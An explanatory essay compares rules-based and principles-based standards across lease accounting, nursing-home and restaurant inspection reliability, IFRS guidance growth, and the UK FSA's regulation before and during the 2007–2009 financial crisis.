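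These studies don't show a consistent effect across incentives, auditors and countries, so they don't support the claim that precise standards cause more earnings management overall. There is better evidence that precise standards affect how companies manage earnings. Auditors reported more transaction structuring under precise standards, and companies had already moved from capital to operating leases after the 1976 standard introduced its numerical tests. Both findings are consistent with companies having more reason to redesign a contract when they can predict the accounting result.

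The newer lease standards provide a further test, because they removed the main benefit of staying under 75% or 90%. Christensen and colleagues found that American companies that want to report less debt now shorten the period of their lease payments instead. Ferreira, Landsman and Rountree (2026) found that companies affected by the new US standard cut their other debt by roughly 7–10% relative to unaffected companies, and that those with more leases to bring onto the balance sheet cut it further. The reductions were concentrated among companies at greater risk of breaching a loan condition and those whose loan contracts were less likely to fix the accounting standards in advance. If a contract uses whatever standards are in force, leases added to the balance sheet can count against the company's debt limit, and repaying other debt helps the company stay within it.

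## Do independent assessors agree more under rules or under principles?

A standard is checkable only if competent assessors with the same facts reach the same verdict. Finance chiefs in one of the lease experiments agreed more with one another under the less precise standard, and researchers who compared nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States also found more agreement under vaguer requirements. Both results are surprising, because precise rules leave assessors less to judge. Evidence from hospitals, restaurants and other areas of accounting is more mixed.

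### How to measure agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how far assessors who judge the same thing independently give the same answer. Suppose two inspectors each pass or fail the same ten firms in each of two industries. Nearly all the firms in one industry are sound, but only about half in the other are. In both industries, the inspectors disagree about two firms, and each passes one that the other fails.

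| | Mostly sound industry | Half-sound industry |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 7 firms | 4 firms |
| Both fail | 1 firm | 4 firms |
| Inspectors disagree | 2 firms | 2 firms |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 50% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Share of failures that both inspectors found | 33% | 67% |

In the mostly sound industry, each inspector passes eight of the ten firms. If each had picked those eight at random, they would have agreed on 68% of the firms on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They actually agreed on 80%. Kappa divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on every firm.

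Correcting for chance agreement can change how reliable a measure looks. In *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S*, research nurses and the homes' own nurses agreed 89% of the time about urinary infections and 91% about incontinence. But infections were rare and incontinence was common, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45 for infections and 0.78 for incontinence.

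### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad principles for nursing homes, which the government called outcome standards. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a "homelike environment". Critics dismissed them as "motherhood statements". At about that time, American inspectors had to check more than 500 federal requirements, and most also had to check state requirements, which brought their total to over a thousand.

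In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) recall being embarrassed by the Australian principles and doubting that anyone could rate them consistently. To test this, their research team placed an independent rater in 50 homes during official inspections. The rater and the government's team of two or three inspectors could not discuss the principles during the visit. Each side then rated the home on all 31 principles as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

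The two sides gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88% of homes before they conferred and 94% afterwards. The researchers also added up each home's ratings, and the reliability of these totals was 0.93 before the two sides conferred and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 is perfect. Chance is unlikely to explain this agreement, because fewer than half the homes met 12 of the 31 principles, and the two sides agreed about failures as readily as about passes.

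The American studies that Braithwaite and Braithwaite reviewed counted how many of the deficiencies cited by one team were also cited by another:

| Location | Homes | Time between inspections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of all deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of all deficiencies |

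### Why more detail made inspectors less consistent

Braithwaite and Braithwaite observed 44 American inspections and 59 Australian ones, and concluded that the American inspectors were competent but had an impossible job. They had too many requirements to check, so they relied on a familiar few. One inspector said that colleagues used 10% of the state regulations repeatedly and never used most of the others.

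When an American team found a problem, it looked for a regulation to cite. Tying a resident to a chair without good reason might breach separate requirements on restraint, doctors' orders, residents' choices and freedom of movement. The team might cite one of these or several, depending on how hard it searched and how severe it wanted to be. The team leader then ticked the remaining requirements as met, usually without reading them. One team passed a home on every dietary requirement because the problems with its food looked too serious to investigate in the time available, but a dietician who came two weeks later failed it on many of them. An Australian team could go through all 31 principles after a visit, list the evidence for and against each, and collect whatever was missing.

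Detailed instructions for checking each requirement caused further disagreement. In New York, inspectors were supposed to judge from a patient's chart whether a bedsore was healing. One inspector watched the nursing care instead and found that it was poor and the sore was getting worse. The officials evaluating the system treated this as a mistake because the inspector had done more than the instructions required. Until 1990, American inspectors had to examine a random sample of residents. Some secretly added residents who seemed neglected and others kept to the sample, so two teams in the same home could examine different evidence.

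The Australian inspectors could settle many questions by asking residents. Two inspectors who may never agree on what good food is can still agree on whether the residents like what they get. Inspectors can disagree about whether to enforce a rule that ignores the residents' interests. In Chicago, a man and a woman in adjoining rooms shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither was able to use the toilet, and moving either resident would have been upsetting, so the inspector let the violation pass but warned the managers that a colleague might not.

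### How far the comparison holds

The difference between the countries is smaller than the percentages suggest. The Australian figures include every rating, even those where both sides were satisfied, while the American ones cover only deficiencies. In the mostly sound industry above, the same two inspectors agree 80% of the time by the Australian measure and 33% by the American one.

Total scores are a fairer comparison. Lee, Gajewski and Thompson (2006), in *Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process*, had two teams inspect homes in Kansas together. The teams' agreement on the number of deficiencies was 0.87, not far below the Australian 0.93, but they often disagreed about which regulation a home had breached and how serious the breach was. This suggests that American inspectors could agree on how bad a home was, and that the long list of rules mainly made them disagree about what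 to cite. The result doesn't refute the earlier ones, because the United States had reformed its inspections before this study.

Differences in timing explain some of the American disagreement, since overlap was highest when both teams visited at once. They can't easily explain why the second teams in Wisconsin and Tennessee found many more deficiencies than the first, even though the homes had had time to correct some. Home size doesn't seem to matter much either. Australian homes were small, with a median of 38 beds, but inspectors rated the large ones about as consistently as the small ones.

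The effect of discussion among inspectors is harder to separate from the effect of the wording. The independent rater had not conferred with the official team when agreement between their totals reached 0.93, but the members of each team had settled their own ratings together. Australian homes had also learned what the principles meant, because 93% of their directors of nursing had attended a course on them. When 410 directors rated their own homes, their total scores correlated at 0.88 with the inspectors'. Braithwaite and Braithwaite argue that vague wording works only when inspectors have to discuss what residents experience. They concede that their samples were small and that their conclusion could be wrong. The study compares two whole systems of inspection, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a regulator changed only the text.

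Broad categories can cause confusion too. In 2013 and 2014 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, tested a system in which teams rated hospitals on safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, gave 286 inspectors ten short descriptions of hospital services and asked which of the five categories each belonged to and how good the service was. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement between individual inspectors was about 0.79 for the rating but only 0.34 for the category. A lack of translators, for example, makes a hospital both less safe for patients who don't speak English and less responsive to their needs. The American inspectors had the same difficulty choosing among hundreds of regulations.

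Boyd and colleagues also cite Dutch research in which inspectors differed widely from one another in how they interpreted their criteria, both in hospitals, where the criteria were loosely structured, and in nursing homes, where they were highly structured.

### What accountants mean by "probable"

Accounting standards often make a decision depend on a word such as "probable". Under IFRS, for example, a company must record a liability for a lawsuit if it will probably have to pay. Koleśnik (2025), in *The Problems of Consistent IFRS Interpretation*, asked accountants and auditors in Poland and the UK what percentage they took "probable" to mean in this requirement. The answers averaged 56% in Poland and 62% in the UK, but they varied widely within each country, with standard deviations of 24 and 17 percentage points.

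Suppose the British answers followed a bell curve, and everyone accepted that a company had a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit. About 45% of the accountants would record the liability, so two chosen at random would agree about half the time. If the chance of losing were 95%, they would agree about 94% of the time. The vague word therefore causes the most disagreement in borderline cases. Replacing it with a number would settle the threshold, but accountants would still have to estimate the company's chance of losing.

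Context and translation also affect how accountants interpret expressions of probability. The Polish accountants required a probability of 64–68% before recording items that would increase profit, compared with 56% for the lawsuit. This fits a national tradition of prudence. In another standard, the Polish translation uses the word for "probable" where the English text has "are expected", and the averages were 55% in Poland and 67% in the UK. Only 75 British accountants replied, under 8% of those asked, so their averages are less certain.

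*Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* compared American accountants with two groups of German speakers, one reading uncertainty terms in German and the other in English. All three groups interpreted the terms differently, and language and culture had a more pervasive effect than translation. Accountants do seem to agree on which terms are stronger. In *Interpretations of Probability Expressions*, accountants in New Zealand ranked the terms much as standard-setters did, but treated many of them as meaning roughly the same probability. Standard-setters could therefore use fewer terms.

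### Leases in Japan and films in Brazil

Tsunogaya, Sugahara and Chand (2016), in *Judgments of auditors on “principles” versus “guidance” in lease accounting standard*, studied how Japanese auditors responded to a principle and to numerical guidance on applying it. The principle, "substantially all", encouraged them to put leases on the balance sheet. Guidance of "approximately 90 percent" discouraged them from doing so, while a stricter "approximately 88 percent" encouraged them only when the client was in serious financial difficulty. The study measured which treatment the auditors favoured, not how often they agreed. Still, it shows a risk in hybrid standards, since adding a number to clarify a principle can discourage the decision that the principle alone would encourage.

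Assessors can also disagree because two reasonably specific provisions overlap. Under IFRS, a film that a studio licenses to broadcasters looks like inventory, because the studio sells the rights in the ordinary course of business, but also like an intangible asset, because it has value but no physical substance. The standard on intangible assets excludes items held for sale in the ordinary course of business, yet lists films as an example of what it covers.

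A 2023 study tested the effect of this overlap on Brazilian accountants. Classifications varied less among accountants who scored high on cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first intuitive answer. Experience in listed, large or audited companies made accountants more consistent in classifying a film's cash flows, but probably not in classifying the film itself, because experience can't resolve a contradiction in the standard.

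### When assessors agree on the wrong answer

Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare reliability without accuracy to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, so everyone who uses it gets the same wrong measurement. Under the old 90% test for leases, every auditor could likewise agree to leave a disguised purchase off the balance sheet.

Rules about paperwork are especially easy to satisfy in this way. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes an American nursing home that inspectors had ordered to include goals in its residents' care plans. The staff wrote goals such as smoking in the room on only three days a week. If two inspectors had checked whether the plans contained goals, both would have said yes.

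Assessors applying principles can also agree simply because none of them investigates very far. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found errors in 10% or more of cases, a problem that Braithwaite and Braithwaite say Australian inspections consistently missed. The Australian inspectors also checked residents' control of their money by reviewing the home's procedures and asking residents and visitors about problems. If one of two teams had audited the accounts and discovered fraud, its rating would have been more accurate, but the teams would have agreed less.

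Assessors can also agree fairly well on individual items and still make serious errors in the final decision. In Uganda, inspectors used a checklist of 67 measures to certify pharmacies in public health facilities. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures* compared their results with an expert inspector's. Median agreement was 71% among the inspectors and 69% with the expert. Yet district inspectors made the right decision about only three of eight pharmacies. They certified four that should have failed, in each case because they differed from the expert on a single critical measure.

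### How assessors learn to agree

In the Australian study, half the disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information and half because they had interpreted the principles differently. Better wording can help only with differences in interpretation, while giving assessors more time, more access and a second reviewer helps with differences in information.

The best evidence on discussion between assessors comes from restaurant inspections in and around Seattle. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, randomly assigned half the food inspectors to visit restaurants in pairs one day a week for 16 weeks, score them separately and then discuss their differences. The pairs disagreed 60% of the time, although they saw identical conditions and the federal model food code runs to nearly 800 pages. For instance, two inspectors who watched the same restaurant make Caesar dressing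 with raw eggs disagreed about whether to cite it.

The health department used these disagreements to choose topics for weekly training and to write guidance. Inspectors in the programme later recorded 17–19% more violations when they worked alone. Most of the increase came from those who had been reluctant to cite anything, so the inspectors' results became more alike. Ho also reports that federal judges in Detroit met weekly in the 1960s to discuss sentences, and that the meetings affected about a third of their decisions.

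Groups were more consistent in England too. When Boyd and colleagues simulated majority votes by five hospital inspectors, agreement on the category rose from 0.34 to 0.55 without discussion. Real discussions can do better or worse than a vote, as the researchers saw some inspectors correct one another and others become more entrenched.

Past decisions can give assessors a common reference point, but only if the decisions are consistent, as in the 1997 experiment with auditors. Assessors also learn from their colleagues, which can make them consistent within one office without making them agree with assessors in other offices. Tsunogaya and colleagues found that the Japanese auditors were strongly influenced by what they thought their colleagues would decide. Australia's nursing-home inspectors agreed closely within each of the two states studied, but Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected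 that inspectors from different states would often have rated the same home differently.

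## Why do principles-based standards accumulate rules?

When accountants disagree about what a principle requires, they often ask the standard-setter for more detail. Schipper (2003), in *Principles-based accounting standards*, argued that US GAAP already rests on recognisable principles and looks rules-based because of the exceptions and guidance around them. On this account, the standard-setter answers companies' and auditors' questions about particular transactions by adding exceptions, thresholds and guidance. These raise new questions, so the text keeps growing.

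*How has IFRS Evolved?*, a study by Kabir forthcoming in Accounting Horizons, describes one such case. The international standard on consolidation required a parent company to consolidate every company it controlled. For example, an investment fund that owned all of a company with $100 million of assets and $70 million of debt had to add both figures to its own accounts. Many people told the IASB that such accounts were of little use. In 2012 the board exempted investment entities, so the fund now reports a single investment at its market value, perhaps $30 million. The board then had to specify who qualified, so it wrote a definition, seven new paragraphs of requirements, 25 paragraphs of guidance and four worked examples. The exemption raised further questions, and the board amended it in 2014.

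### Who asks for more detail?

Melone (2004), in *United States Accounting Standards*, reports the FASB's 2002 explanation. Companies ask for some exceptions because the principle would make their profits more volatile, and for other exceptions to ease the move to a new standard. Investors and companies also want detail so that different companies report similar transactions in the same way. Melone adds, more cynically, that detailed guidance makes it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor who will accept its preferred treatment.

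Auditors also want protection if someone challenges their decisions later. Michael Crooch, a member of the FASB, said in Accounting Today's *FASB struggles with the line between principles & rules* that pointing to a particular sentence in a standard was more comfortable than relying on judgment and defending it afterwards. Regulators add to the pressure for detailed rules if they accept only one answer. CFO reported a speech in which Edmund Jenkins of the FASB said the board could hardly abandon detailed standards until the SEC's staff accepted that companies might apply a principle differently in good faith.

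Regulators may also want new rules to close loopholes. Kabureck warns that each rule written for this purpose "just becomes another workaround opportunity". A regulator who expects such workarounds may prefer a principle, so the wish to prevent abuse can lead to either kind of standard.

Accountants who favour principles still ask for guidance. In a survey by ICAS, the Scottish accountancy body, 90% of the 199 respondents preferred principles, according to the blog Professional Judgment Matters. But they named lawsuits and regulators' challenges to their judgments among the main obstacles. The FASB's advisory council recommended both simpler language and more examples in its annual survey, Compliance Week reported.

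Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2016), in *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in U.S. GAAP*, tested five possible causes of detail by comparing American standards with one another and over time. Litigation risk and the complexity of the subject were most consistently linked with detail. The evidence was weaker for the frequency of a transaction, the age of the standard and regulators' wish to prevent abuse. Standard-setters seem to respond more to litigation risk and complexity than to frequency, although Kaplow's cost argument implies that frequent transactions should have more rules.

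These results are correlations. Donelson and colleagues caution that they could not fully separate a standard's complexity from that of the transactions it covers, and that market and political forces shape the standards. But if American courts and business practices do cause the detail in the standards, a new set of principles would probably accumulate rules in the United States too.

### Do detailed rules protect companies from lawsuits?

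Detailed rules might protect a company that followed them from lawsuits, or give investors a "roadmap" for suing one that did not. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler tested both possibilities in *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation* (2012), using 353 class actions that American investors filed between 1996 and 2005. In 189 of these cases, the company had restated its earnings, admitting that earlier figures were wrong. They also examined 84 restatements that led to no lawsuit, as CFO reported.

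Companies that restated their earnings were less likely to face a lawsuit if they had broken a more rules-based standard. In the 164 lawsuits without a restatement, investors tended to allege breaches of principles, because they had only public information and no specific evidence that the company had broken a rule. Once investors had sued, the type of standard was not measurably related to the lawsuit's outcome.

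Mergenthaler's explanation, in the University of Iowa article, is that a company can more plausibly describe a breach of a complicated standard as an innocent mistake. Crooch described a different protection, in which an auditor points to a sentence in the standard to show that the client complied. These companies had admitted an error, and they benefited because investors could not easily prove intent. Complexity can therefore protect a company even when it makes compliance harder to check.

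Gelter (2020), in *Accounting and Convergence in Corporate Governance*, argues that rules suit American accountants better because investors sue more often in the United States than in the UK and elsewhere. The lawsuit study supports the claim that rules reduce the risk of being sued, though it covers only American companies.

### How much has IFRS grown?

Several researchers measure accumulated rules with a score from 0 to 4. In Kabir's version, a standard gets one point if it contains an exception and another if it contains a bright line. It gets a third point if it is among the longest tenth of all international standards in the four years studied, and a fourth if its mandatory guidance is in the top tenth by number of words. The standard on events after the balance sheet date scored 0 in all four years. The revenue standard scored 4 in 2022, while the standards it replaced had scored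 1 in 2001.

The average score rose from 1.35 in 2001 to 1.38 in 2005, 1.43 in 2010 and 1.67 in 2022. Most standards kept the same score, but the standards for revenue and insurance each rose from 1 to 4. If both had stayed at 1, the 2022 average would have been 1.51. The overall rise is statistically significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which looks for an increase and ignores the possibility of a fall. A second version of the score, which counts pieces of guidance instead of words, rose from 1.41 to 1.51, a change that could easily be due to chance.

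The word counts show a much larger change. Kabir compared ten new standards, as first issued, with the ones they replaced:

| Part of the text | Old standards (words) | New standards (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 71,438 | 71,218 |
| Mandatory guidance | 2,894 | 95,587 |
| Non-mandatory guidance and examples | 10,139 | 96,079 |
| Total | 84,471 | 262,884 |

The main text stayed almost the same length, so nearly all the growth was in guidance. The standard on financial instruments alone accounts for 46% of the increase. It had about 81,000 words of guidance, while its predecessor had none in 2001.

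The score can miss growth like this because it records only whether a standard has a feature or falls in the top tenth. A standard with one bright line gets the same point as a standard with ten. The lease standard scored 1 before and after its replacement, although its text grew from about 6,000 words to 30,000.

Much of the guidance came from public consultation. For the seven new standards whose drafts are available, 65% of the increase in length came after the IASB published a draft for comment. People asked how to separate the promises in a sales contract, how to tell whether a contract contains a lease, and how to decide whether one company controls another. The 2007–2009 financial crisis led to more guidance because governments and their advisers wanted banks to recognise loan losses earlier and companies to disclose more about off-balance-sheet entities.

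Kabir also studied 62 maintenance projects, in which the IASB amended or interpreted its standards between 2007 and 2022. The projects dealt with 111 major issues and added a net 817 paragraphs, about a quarter of which concerned only start dates and the transition to new requirements. The IASB often gave more than one reason for acting on an issue. It cited unclear requirements 52 times, gaps 20 times, burdensome requirements 17 times, differences in practice 16 times, inconsistent standards 14 times and convergence with US GAAP only eight times. Twenty-seven projects created new exceptions, including temporary relief for tenants whose landlords reduced their rent during the COVID-19 pandemic.

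### Requests that the IASB refused

The IFRS Interpretations Committee also published 214 "agenda decisions" in these years, each explaining why it would not take up a request. Its most common reason, in 132 of them, was that the standards already contained enough guidance. One person pointed out that the definition of a manager's close family did not mention parents. The committee replied in 2015 that the relatives listed in the definition were only examples, and that companies had to use judgment.

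The 214 decisions are all refusals, so they show that the committee often resisted pressure for new rules, but not what proportion of requests it refused. Some refusals still answered the question submitted. In 2020 the committee considered a contract for the use of a ship. The contract fixed many decisions in advance and let the customer make the rest. The committee declined to write new guidance but concluded that the contract was a lease. Accountants with similar contracts now have an answer, but neither the score nor the word count includes it.

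The IASB has also refused requests for guidance. When it reviewed its standard on market values, many people asked how to judge whether a market was "active". The board replied that this required judgment and that practitioners had developed their own guidance.

### Is IFRS still principles-based?

*The effect of the FASB-IASB convergence project* (Lin, Pownall and colleagues, 2025) combined the rules score with a new score for principles. It found that IFRS was more principles-based than US GAAP before the two boards began to align their standards. Afterwards, IFRS became relatively more rules-based and US GAAP relatively more principles-based, which the paper attributes to compromise between the boards.

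More evidence supports the change in IFRS than the change in US GAAP. *Are changes in international accounting standards making them more complex?* (Morais, 2019) also found that amendments raised the rules score of IFRS, including for standards in the joint programme. But *Essays on the U.S. GAAP-IFRS Convergence Project, the Nature of Accounting Standards* (Sawani, 2016), an earlier dissertation by one of Lin's co-authors, found that US GAAP had hardly changed.

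Kabir agrees that IFRS has become more rules-based, but thinks requests from companies, auditors and others contributed more to this than convergence did. The maintenance projects support this view. The evidence from the new standards is less clear, because the boards worked jointly on revenue, leases and mergers, and people also asked for more guidance on the drafts. Kabir also relies on the IASB's published reasons, and concedes that a standard-setter may not always give its real ones.

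The other disagreement is about what "principles-based" means. Lin and colleagues judge the standards by features of their text. Kabir calls an approach principles-based if the standard-setter states a principle, gives guidance on applying it and tells companies to focus on the principle. These tests can conflict, as the merger standard shows. The old version let companies account for some mergers by "uniting of interests", the international name for pooling. Its replacement, which the IASB revised in 2008, treats every merger as a purchase. The main text is much shorter, but the mandatory guidance grew from about 1,200 words to 9,700. The standard's rules score rose from 2 to 3, even though it applies one principle more consistently.

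Kabir's test is too easy to pass, since a standard-setter could keep stating principles while adding so much guidance that nobody needed to consult the principles. Kabir recognises this danger but notes that IFRS still has an override for cases where following a requirement would prevent fair presentation. In the ICAS survey, 64% of respondents thought IFRS was very or mainly rules-based. Neither study of the texts measured whether accountants start from the principle or go straight to the guidance.

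### When does more detail make compliance easier to check?

Guidance helps an outsider most when it specifies what evidence a company must produce. The IFRS standard on market values requires companies to use observable information, such as market prices, as far as possible, and sorts the information into three levels by how observable it is. An investor can then see how far a valuation depends on the company's own estimates. Benston and colleagues argue that standards based on market values need a lot of such guidance, because managers otherwise have too much room for judgment.

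More guidance does not always lead to more agreement. Harding and Xu (2011), in *Financial reporting comparability*, found that guidance on ambiguous principles made Chinese accountants' judgments less comparable. American nursing-home inspectors disagreed partly because they had so many requirements to choose from.

Detailed rules are easiest to game when a small, cheap change to a transaction produces a large change in the accounts. Under IFRS, an investor with "significant influence" over another company must include its share of that company's profits and losses in its own. An investor with at least 20% of the votes is presumed to have that influence. A company that buys 19% of a loss-making start-up can therefore keep the losses out of its own profit more easily than one that buys 20%. Nobes (2005) argues in *Rules-Based Standards and the Lack of Principles in Accounting* that standards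 often need rules like this because they start from the wrong principle, and that a better principle could give more precision without them.

The new lease standard partly supports Nobes. Companies had exploited the line between two kinds of lease, and the IASB removed it by putting nearly all leases on the balance sheet, but the text became five times as long. More than half of the extra words are non-mandatory guidance and examples, which create no new thresholds by themselves.

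A standard-setter can also stop a list of requirements from becoming a safe harbour. The old merger standard only listed what a company had to disclose. The new one states what investors should be able to learn about a merger, lists specific disclosures, and requires more if those are not enough. An auditor can check the list item by item, but deciding whether the company must disclose more still takes judgment.

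## How did the UK's principles-based financial regulation work, and what did the 2007–2009 crisis show?

In the years before the financial crisis, the FSA, then the UK's financial regulator, tried to rely less on its detailed rules, whereas standard-setters in accounting kept adding detail to their principles. The same FSA principles covered both its conduct regulation, which concerns how banks, insurers and advisers treat their customers, and its prudential regulation, which concerns whether those firms are financially sound. The FSA used the principles aggressively to change how firms treated the public, but made little use of them to question how large banks financed themselves.

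### Eleven principles and 8,500 pages of rules

British financial regulators had used general principles since 1990, according to Black, Hopper and Band's *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (2007). The FSA's Principles for Businesses were eleven short requirements. Principle 1 required a firm to "conduct its business with integrity", Principle 4 to "maintain adequate financial resources", and Principle 6 to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly".

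The FSA also had many rules. In February 2007 its chairman, Callum McCarthy, put them at 8,500 pages and said that one could equally describe the FSA as "rule bound", as Georgosouli (2008) notes in *The nature of the FSA policy of rule use*. European law required many of these rules, so the FSA could not delete them. Where it had a choice, it made large cuts. It reduced its money-laundering rules to two pages and left the detail to industry guidance. It also replaced its conduct-of-business rulebook with one about half as long, Investment Executive reported.

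In April 2007 the FSA published *Principles-based Regulation: Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter*, a paper on how it meant to go further, and held a conference on the subject the same day, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation* (2007). Black summarises the FSA's four reasons:

- Effectiveness: detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct, such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public.
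- Durability: requirements that focus on outcomes adapt better to a fast-changing market.
- Accessibility: senior managers and small firms can understand a few principles more easily than a mass of detailed requirements.
- Substantive compliance: a large volume of rules draws firms' attention to the wording and away from the purpose.

Firms that the FSA considered well controlled and well managed could expect less supervision and possibly lower capital requirements in return, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*. This was risky because a regulator that supervises a firm less has fewer chances to discover that its good opinion of the firm was wrong.

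### "Light touch" regulation

Politicians liked the approach because London was competing with New York for international banking business. Black describes principles-based regulation as a weapon in that contest. It let ministers present London as a place where regulators gave firms flexibility and kept their costs down.

People called this "light touch" regulation. According to *The Trajectory of Regulatory Reform in the UK*, the FSA later described the term as something of a caricature and denied ever having used it. But in June 2005 McCarthy had written to assure the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators applied to banks of similar size. The FSA disclosed this letter in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). Adair Turner, who became chairman in September 2008, told a parliamentary committee that the FSA had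 been under pressure to explain why it was "so heavy and intrusive".

### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA's supervision of retail business, meaning sales to ordinary members of the public, was anything but light. Its Treating Customers Fairly programme was an application of Principle 6, and the FSA ran it largely without writing new rules. In July 2006 it set out six outcomes that firms had to achieve:

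1. Customers can be confident that fair treatment is central to the firm's culture.
2. Firms design products for identified groups of customers and market them to those groups.
3. Customers receive clear information before, during and after a sale.
4. Any advice is suitable for the customer's circumstances.
5. Products and service are as good as firms have led customers to expect.
6. Customers face no unreasonable barriers if they want to change product, switch provider, make a claim or complain.

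Each firm had to define what fair treatment meant in its own business, look for shortfalls, and plan how to correct them. The FSA gave firms until the end of March 2007 to start carrying out their plans. Firms also had to produce management information to show that they were achieving the outcomes, and to use mystery shoppers, people who pose as customers to test the sales staff.

Suppose a bank sells a five-year investment bond. A rule might require a risk warning in the brochure, which an inspector could check by reading it. Under Treating Customers Fairly, the bank also had to consider which customers it had designed the bond for, whether commission encouraged staff to sell it to anyone else, and how it treated customers who needed their money early. Black and colleagues call this attention to product design a radical change, because regulators had previously concentrated on sales and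 advice.

Requiring this evidence made it easier for the FSA to obtain the facts, but firms and supervisors still disagreed about what the facts proved. Firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys to show they had sold suitable products. The FSA objected that financial products are hard to understand, so a customer can be satisfied with an unsuitable one. In 2007, Black and colleagues also found it unclear how the FSA would measure the six outcomes, or what would happen to a firm that failed to achieve them.

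The programme did not end mis-selling. Banks later paid tens of billions of pounds in compensation over payment protection insurance, which is meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or job loss. They had sold some of it while the programme was running.

Black gives two reasons why the FSA could be so intrusive in retail markets but not in the big banks' wholesale business (their dealings with other institutions and large investors). First, retail customers are voters, and mis-selling had a long history. Second, retail business is harder to move abroad, so firms could not credibly threaten to take it to New York.

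### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, whereas its competitors had more deposits from savers. This borrowing became hard to renew in August 2007, and in September the Bank of England had to give the lender emergency loans.

Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision. It lengthened the interval between the bank's major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Between reviews, supervisors were supposed to monitor the bank on a "close and continuous" basis to catch any new risks.

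*The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports what the FSA's internal auditors found when they examined what supervisors had done between January 2005 and August 2007. Supervisors held no "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the seven took place on a single day and the other two were telephone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007.

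Until February 2007, teams that mainly supervised insurance companies also supervised the bank, and three heads of department were responsible for it during the period. It was the only "high impact" firm without a programme for reducing its risks. The FSA did not require supervisors to give its risk panels developed financial analysis, so a panel could easily miss how unusual the bank's funding was. Black adds that the rest of the FSA assumed far more monitoring was taking place.

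The wording of the principles did not cause these failures. The FSA could demand information from Northern Rock and had considerable power to decide what "adequate financial resources" meant. It could have checked whether the bank's funding was adequate, but it made little attempt to. A numerical limit on market borrowing might have helped, since a breach would have been obvious from the bank's accounts. But the FSA would first have had to recognise this kind of borrowing as a danger.

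The FSA maintained that better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. Its board saw the problem as one of execution and confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation", in a statement that Mondo Visione published in March 2008.

### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in October 2008 was harder to blame on poor execution of the FSA's approach. The government put £45.5 billion into the bank to prevent its collapse, and by December 2011 its stake was worth about £20 billion. The FSA concluded that, with one exception, its supervisors had carried out the approach as intended, and that the approach itself was flawed.

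Senior managers at the FSA had deliberately given low priority to liquidity, a bank's ability to make payments when they are due. They had also assigned too few people to prudential supervision, partly because they considered fair treatment of customers more urgent. In 2007 RBS led the takeover of a Dutch bank, ABN AMRO, based on information amounting to "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS did not need the FSA's approval for the takeover. The FSA's lawyers later saw little chance of punishing anyone for relying on so little information, because no code or standard specified how thoroughly a bank should investigate a company before buying it.

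### Four diagnoses

In the FSA's *Turner Review* (2009), Turner blamed regulators' excessive confidence in self-correcting markets and in the judgment of bank managers. Supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had the right systems and reporting lines, but did not challenge its business strategy. The FSA's prudential staff had also spent much of their time introducing Basel II, a new international agreement on bank capital, and neglected risks that it did not address.

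Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, put more of the blame on people. In a March 2009 speech quoted by Investment Executive, he said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". Earlier research offers some support for this. Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who argued that bright-line rules work better against firms that neither know what they should do nor want to do it, because a supervisor can point to the rule. But the FSA's own account of RBS is mainly about poor decisions. Honesty would not have been enough, because managers who sincerely believe that a takeover is safe will also believe that they are complying with a principle of prudence.

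Black suggests that the FSA was arguably "not principles based enough". Treating Customers Fairly had shown that the FSA could demand evidence and challenge a firm's decisions based on one principle, but it never supervised banks' finances this way. Different parts of the organisation had developed the principles and the risk assessment system, and the two had little connection. When supervisors assessed a bank's risks, they did not ask whether its funding met Principle 4. The FSA mainly used the principles when considering enforcement, after something had gone wrong.

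This shows that principles need not be lenient, but Treating Customers Fairly would have been difficult to copy elsewhere. It required a great deal of work from supervisors, and the FSA admitted that it had favoured conduct over prudential matters. A similar programme for bank funding would have needed many more specialists.

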